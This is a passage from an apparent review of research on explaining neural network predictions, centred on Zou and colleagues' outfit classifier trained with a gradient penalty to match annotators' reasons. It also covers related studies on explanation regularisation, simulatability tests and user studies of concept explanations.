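| IFIV | No | 73.3% | 35.9% |
| Zou and colleagues' score | No | 73.3% | 38.9% |
| The same score, linear penalty | Yes | 72.8% | 68.3% |
| The same score, squared penalty | Yes | 72.1% | 73.8% |
| The same score, cross-entropy penalty | Yes | 74.8% | 76.7% |
| Separate reason classifier | Yes | 74.4% | 74.8% |

Without training on the experts' reasons, both scores did little better than the 33.3% expected from picking one of three reasons at random. Always naming the most common reason would have scored at least a third and possibly more than 38.9%, but the paper doesn't report how often each reason occurs. The difference between IFIV and the new score is also smaller than the variation between training runs.

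A program that called every outfit normal would have had about the same judgment accuracy as the networks, because 73.8% of the test outfits were normal. On a second test set of randomly paired tops and bottoms, 61.2% of the outfits were normal and the networks judged about 70% correctly, so they did learn something. Reason accuracy was about the same on both sets.

These low scores don't necessarily contradict IFIV's success at finding planted flaws 82% to 99% of the time, because the two studies used different models and tasks. They also defined the right answer differently. Tangseng and Okatani used the feature they had altered, which they knew mattered to their network, partly because human judgments of outfits are costly to collect and often subjective. Zou and colleagues used the annotators' answers, so even a score that was perfectly faithful to the model could fail.

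### Why the rankings disagreed with the experts

One possible cause is that the score describes the network badly. "Design" covers three of the five groups of units, so if the groups are equal in size, averaging divides its total by three times as many units as for colour or print. The score also ignores negative evidence. However, Zou and colleagues tried six versions of the formula on networks without reason training, and the best were only slightly more accurate than plain gradient times activation. The score could still be at fault, because all six versions depend on the same derivatives and would fail together if the network had saturated. The paper doesn't report a direct test of the score, which would replace each factor's units with their average values and measure the change in the lead over "normal".

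The network may also have used different evidence from the experts. The judgment labels don't include reasons, so the network could learn any pattern that predicts them. If most of the striped bottoms in the training set belonged to good outfits, the network could rely on stripes even where the annotators had praised the colours. This seems the most likely main cause, because a network whose predictions often differed from the experts' judgments had probably not learned their reasons either.

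The labels may also cause some of the disagreement. An outfit can clash in both colour and print, but the annotators named only one decisive reason, so a ranking that puts the other one first counts as wrong. Random inconsistency among the annotators can't explain an accuracy of 38.9%, because a separate classifier with the same features predicted their reasons 74.8% of the time. A consistent habit could explain some of the disagreement. If annotators always named colour when both clashed, the classifier would learn to do the same, while a gradient score that correctly put print slightly ahead would be counted as wrong every time. Asking annotators to list every reason that applied would show how often this happens.

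Even careful human reasons may be a poor standard for a model. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) studied the words people had marked as justifying a label in six text datasets. They tested whether a model could make its prediction from those words alone, and whether removing them changed the prediction. The human reasons did not always do well on either test, and results varied greatly between models and classes.

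### Training the gradients to match

To bring the ranking closer to the experts' reasons, Zou and colleagues add a penalty during training. For each good or bad outfit, the most successful version works as follows:

1. Run the outfit through the network to get the unit values and the three logits.
2. Differentiate the logits for the correct judgment and for "normal" with respect to every unit.
3. Compute $F_r = \mathrm{contrib}^+_{\text{correct}}(r) - \mathrm{contrib}^+_{\text{normal}}(r)$ for colour, print and design.
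4. Apply softmax to the three values and compute the loss for the annotated reason $r^*$: $$L_{\text{reason}} = -\log \frac{e^{F_{r^*}}}{\sum_r e^{F_r}}.$$
5. Add this to the ordinary loss, $L = L_{\text{judgment}} + \alpha L_{\text{reason}}$, and update the weights.

Suppose the annotators liked an outfit for its colours, but the values are 0.2 for colour, 0.5 for print and 0.1 for design. Softmax gives colour 31%, for a loss of 1.18. If training changes the values to 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, colour gets 51% and the loss falls to 0.67. The linear penalty is the gap between the largest value and the correct one, which is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in the first case. The squared penalty is then 0.09.

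The reason loss contains derivatives, so updating the weights requires second derivatives, which standard software can compute. The "gradient penalty" is meant to make the annotated factor's score larger than the others, not to make gradients small. Increasing $\alpha$ generally improved reason accuracy, but judgment accuracy eventually dropped. At $\alpha = 1$, the cross-entropy penalty nearly doubled reason accuracy without reducing judgment accuracy.

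### Whether training changes the evidence or only the ranking

The trained ranking was about as accurate as the separate reason classifier (76.7% against 74.8%, with a standard deviation of more than 3 points for each). This similarity should be interpreted cautiously because the penalty effectively turns the three $F_r$ values into the outputs of a reason classifier. The network can reduce the penalty by relying more on the factor the experts named, but it can also do so by changing its gradients without changing what it relies on.

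For example, suppose colour and print each have one unit, and the "good" logit is 0.2 × print plus a colour term, which is 6 × colour up to a colour value of 0.5 and constant above that. Suppose also that the "normal" logit depends on neither. For an outfit with a colour value of 0.9 and a print value of 1, colour's derivative is zero, so print ranks first. If the experts also gave print as their reason, the ranking is correct by their standard. But setting print to zero would lower the logit by only 0.2, while setting colour to zero would lower it by 3. The network could also encode colour information in the print units, since the print features may contain it.

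Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested for this kind of change in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They trained the model so that one explanation score would pick out the words in human rationales. Then they checked whether DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through the layers and was not used in training, also picked out those words. In the table, perfect agreement is 100, and a random ranking of the words would give 50. Classification is measured by F1, where 100 is also perfect.

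| Score used in training | Agreement on that score, before and after | Agreement on DecompX, before and after | Classification, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention, ordinary penalty | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.5 → 57.8 | 94.4 → 94.3 |
| Input times gradient, ordinary penalty | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.5 → 57.6 | 94.4 → 94.1 |
| Input times gradient, strictly enforced | 50.7 → 81.5 | 57.5 → 64.8 | 94.4 → 91.6 |

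Training the attention scores made them resemble human explanations much more closely but hardly changed the DecompX results. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model had satisfied the penalty in its top layer while still using much the same words. An ordinary penalty on input times gradient had little effect. Strict enforcement changed both measures, which suggests a real change in the evidence the model used, but it made classification worse. On a different set of film reviews, the classification score fell from 91.0 to 75.8, with large differences between runs.

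The outfit result looks more like the attention case, since agreement with the experts rose sharply without lowering accuracy. This is only a hint, because choosing one of three factors is easier than marking the right words, and the experts' reasons may have helped the network judge outfits. Ablating each factor before and after training would give much better evidence.

A medical study found a similar gap between agreement and faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain tumour classifier to keep its Grad-CAM heatmaps consistent when a scan was flipped or cropped. The brightest point then fell inside the tumour outlined by radiologists in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%. Faithfulness did not clearly improve: an insertion test got better (0.73 to 0.78), a deletion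 test got worse (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better), and a test that removed whole regions stayed at 0.57. Unlike the outfit study, this one didn't use the experts' outlines in training. It covered only one dataset and one random seed.

A gradient penalty can also target reliance on a known bias. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) added artificial timestamps to the photographs of one class, so a network could learn the timestamp as a shortcut. They found the direction $\mathbf{h}$ that represented the timestamp in a hidden layer and penalized $(\nabla z \cdot \mathbf{h})^2$, the squared sensitivity of the output to that direction. They froze this layer and all earlier ones, so $\mathbf{h}$ kept its meaning while the rest of the network changed. Zou and colleagues' penalty also changes the small networks that produce the colour, print and design units, so nothing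 keeps the meaning of those units fixed. In Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues' tests with artificial biases, ordinary linear classifiers estimated the bias direction poorly, with a cosine similarity below 0.6 to the true direction, compared with over 0.9 for a simpler correlation method.

Zou and colleagues edited the colour or print of a good outfit, and both the network's judgment and its stated reason changed accordingly. They conclude from this that the network had learned the reasons for its judgments. The edits show that it responded to colour and print in these examples. But a few chosen examples can't show how often this happens, and a network trained without the penalty might have responded in the same way. The edits also don't show that colour mattered more than print in the original outfit. A stronger test would be to edit each factor in turn, by comparable amounts and across many outfits,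 in networks trained with and without the penalty. If the penalty changed what the network relied on, editing the factor the experts named would change the judgment more often in the network trained with the penalty than in the one trained without it.

If the penalty changes only the ranking, it does harm by hiding disagreement with experts, which can be a useful warning that a model relies on the wrong evidence. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes plausibility as an incentive of the person explaining, not a property of the explanation, and calls its pursuit in AI explanations an ethical issue.

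### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is a more practical test than agreement. It measures how well someone who has seen a model's explanations can predict its outputs. The person has to learn the model's reasons but doesn't have to agree with them.

In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues ran this test with language models instead of people as simulators. They first described a text classification task to the simulator, sometimes with a summary of the concepts that mattered most for each class. They then showed it 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with a list of the important concepts for each text. The simulator then had to predict the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier had got half of the 40 texts wrong, so a simulator could not predict its outputs well just by classifying the texts correctly.

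Explanations made no clear difference when the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, was given the real class names. It seems to have reached its answers without using the concepts. When the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. But explanations of individual texts added nothing once the simulator had the summary for each class.

That last result is discouraging for rankings of single predictions, but the test measures only what the simulator learned about the classifier in general. A ranking could still help someone understand a particular text or photograph. The classifiers' final layers also used the same weights for every text, so the individual explanations may have largely repeated the summaries. GPT-4o-mini and the two Gemini 1.5 models used for comparison are now old. Poché and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown people would rank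 the explanation methods in the same order.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, ran a similar test with 465 people. Their method ranks the units that feed an image classifier's linear final layer by gradient times activation. It adds each unit's contributions to all the class logits in that order and stops once the original class has the highest logit. For a typical image, this took between one and seven units, depending on the network. The method then highlights the image regions that each unit depends on, so participants saw highlighted pictures instead of named attributes.

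Participants studied examples and then predicted the classifier's output for new images shown without explanations. The table shows how often they were right, averaged over three sessions.

| Task | No explanation | Saliency maps | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (a biased model) | 68.2% | 63.0% | 85.3% |
| Otter or beaver (a strategy people may not notice) | 89.0% | 88.8% | 98.1% |
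| Kit fox or red fox (a model's failures) | 85.7% | 79.7% | 83.8% |

Explanations helped most with the biased model, whose outputs people had trouble predicting from their own knowledge of huskies and wolves. A faithful explanation of that model would still do badly on agreement with experts, because an expert wouldn't give the model's bias as a reason for calling an animal a wolf. For otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report significant gains only over two rival explanation methods. For the foxes, no explanation method beat having no explanation.

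### User studies of attribute explanations

Many user studies test whether people understand the attributes, which is easier than testing how the attributes affect a prediction. For *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched highlighted concepts to sets of example images and described them in a word or two. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues collected 38 complete responses on whether the latents in their classifier were interpretable. Such studies can show that people understand an attribute's name or examples, but not that the attribute affected the model's prediction.

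*Concepts from Representations* (2026) goes further and asks volunteers whether there is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction. But a volunteer who sees only an image, a list of attributes and a label cannot observe what caused the model's output. The answer can only reflect plausibility, meaning whether the attributes seem like good reasons for the label. The models had classified every image in the study correctly, so a list of the class's usual attributes would probably have scored well.

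Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had people work with concept bottleneck models. Twelve dermatology clinicians diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 other participants played blackjack with a model's advice. Showing the blackjack players the model's predicted attributes, such as the total of the cards in their hand, raised their accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Some participants could also change the attributes and see whether the model's prediction changed, but this brought no significant further gain.

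Explanations can also fail to stop people from trusting a model too much. When the clinicians didn't change any attributes, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it classified only 70% of the images correctly. When they changed attributes, they agreed with its original prediction 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues infer that changing attributes helped people judge how far to trust the model. But the clinicians may have changed attributes mainly when they already doubted the prediction.

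Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes altered the predicted diagnosis. Their changes often made the attributes more accurate without making the diagnosis more accurate, which suggests that the model weighted the attributes differently than the clinicians would have. The clinicians could see the value of each attribute, but they had to move the sliders to find out which ones affected the diagnosis.
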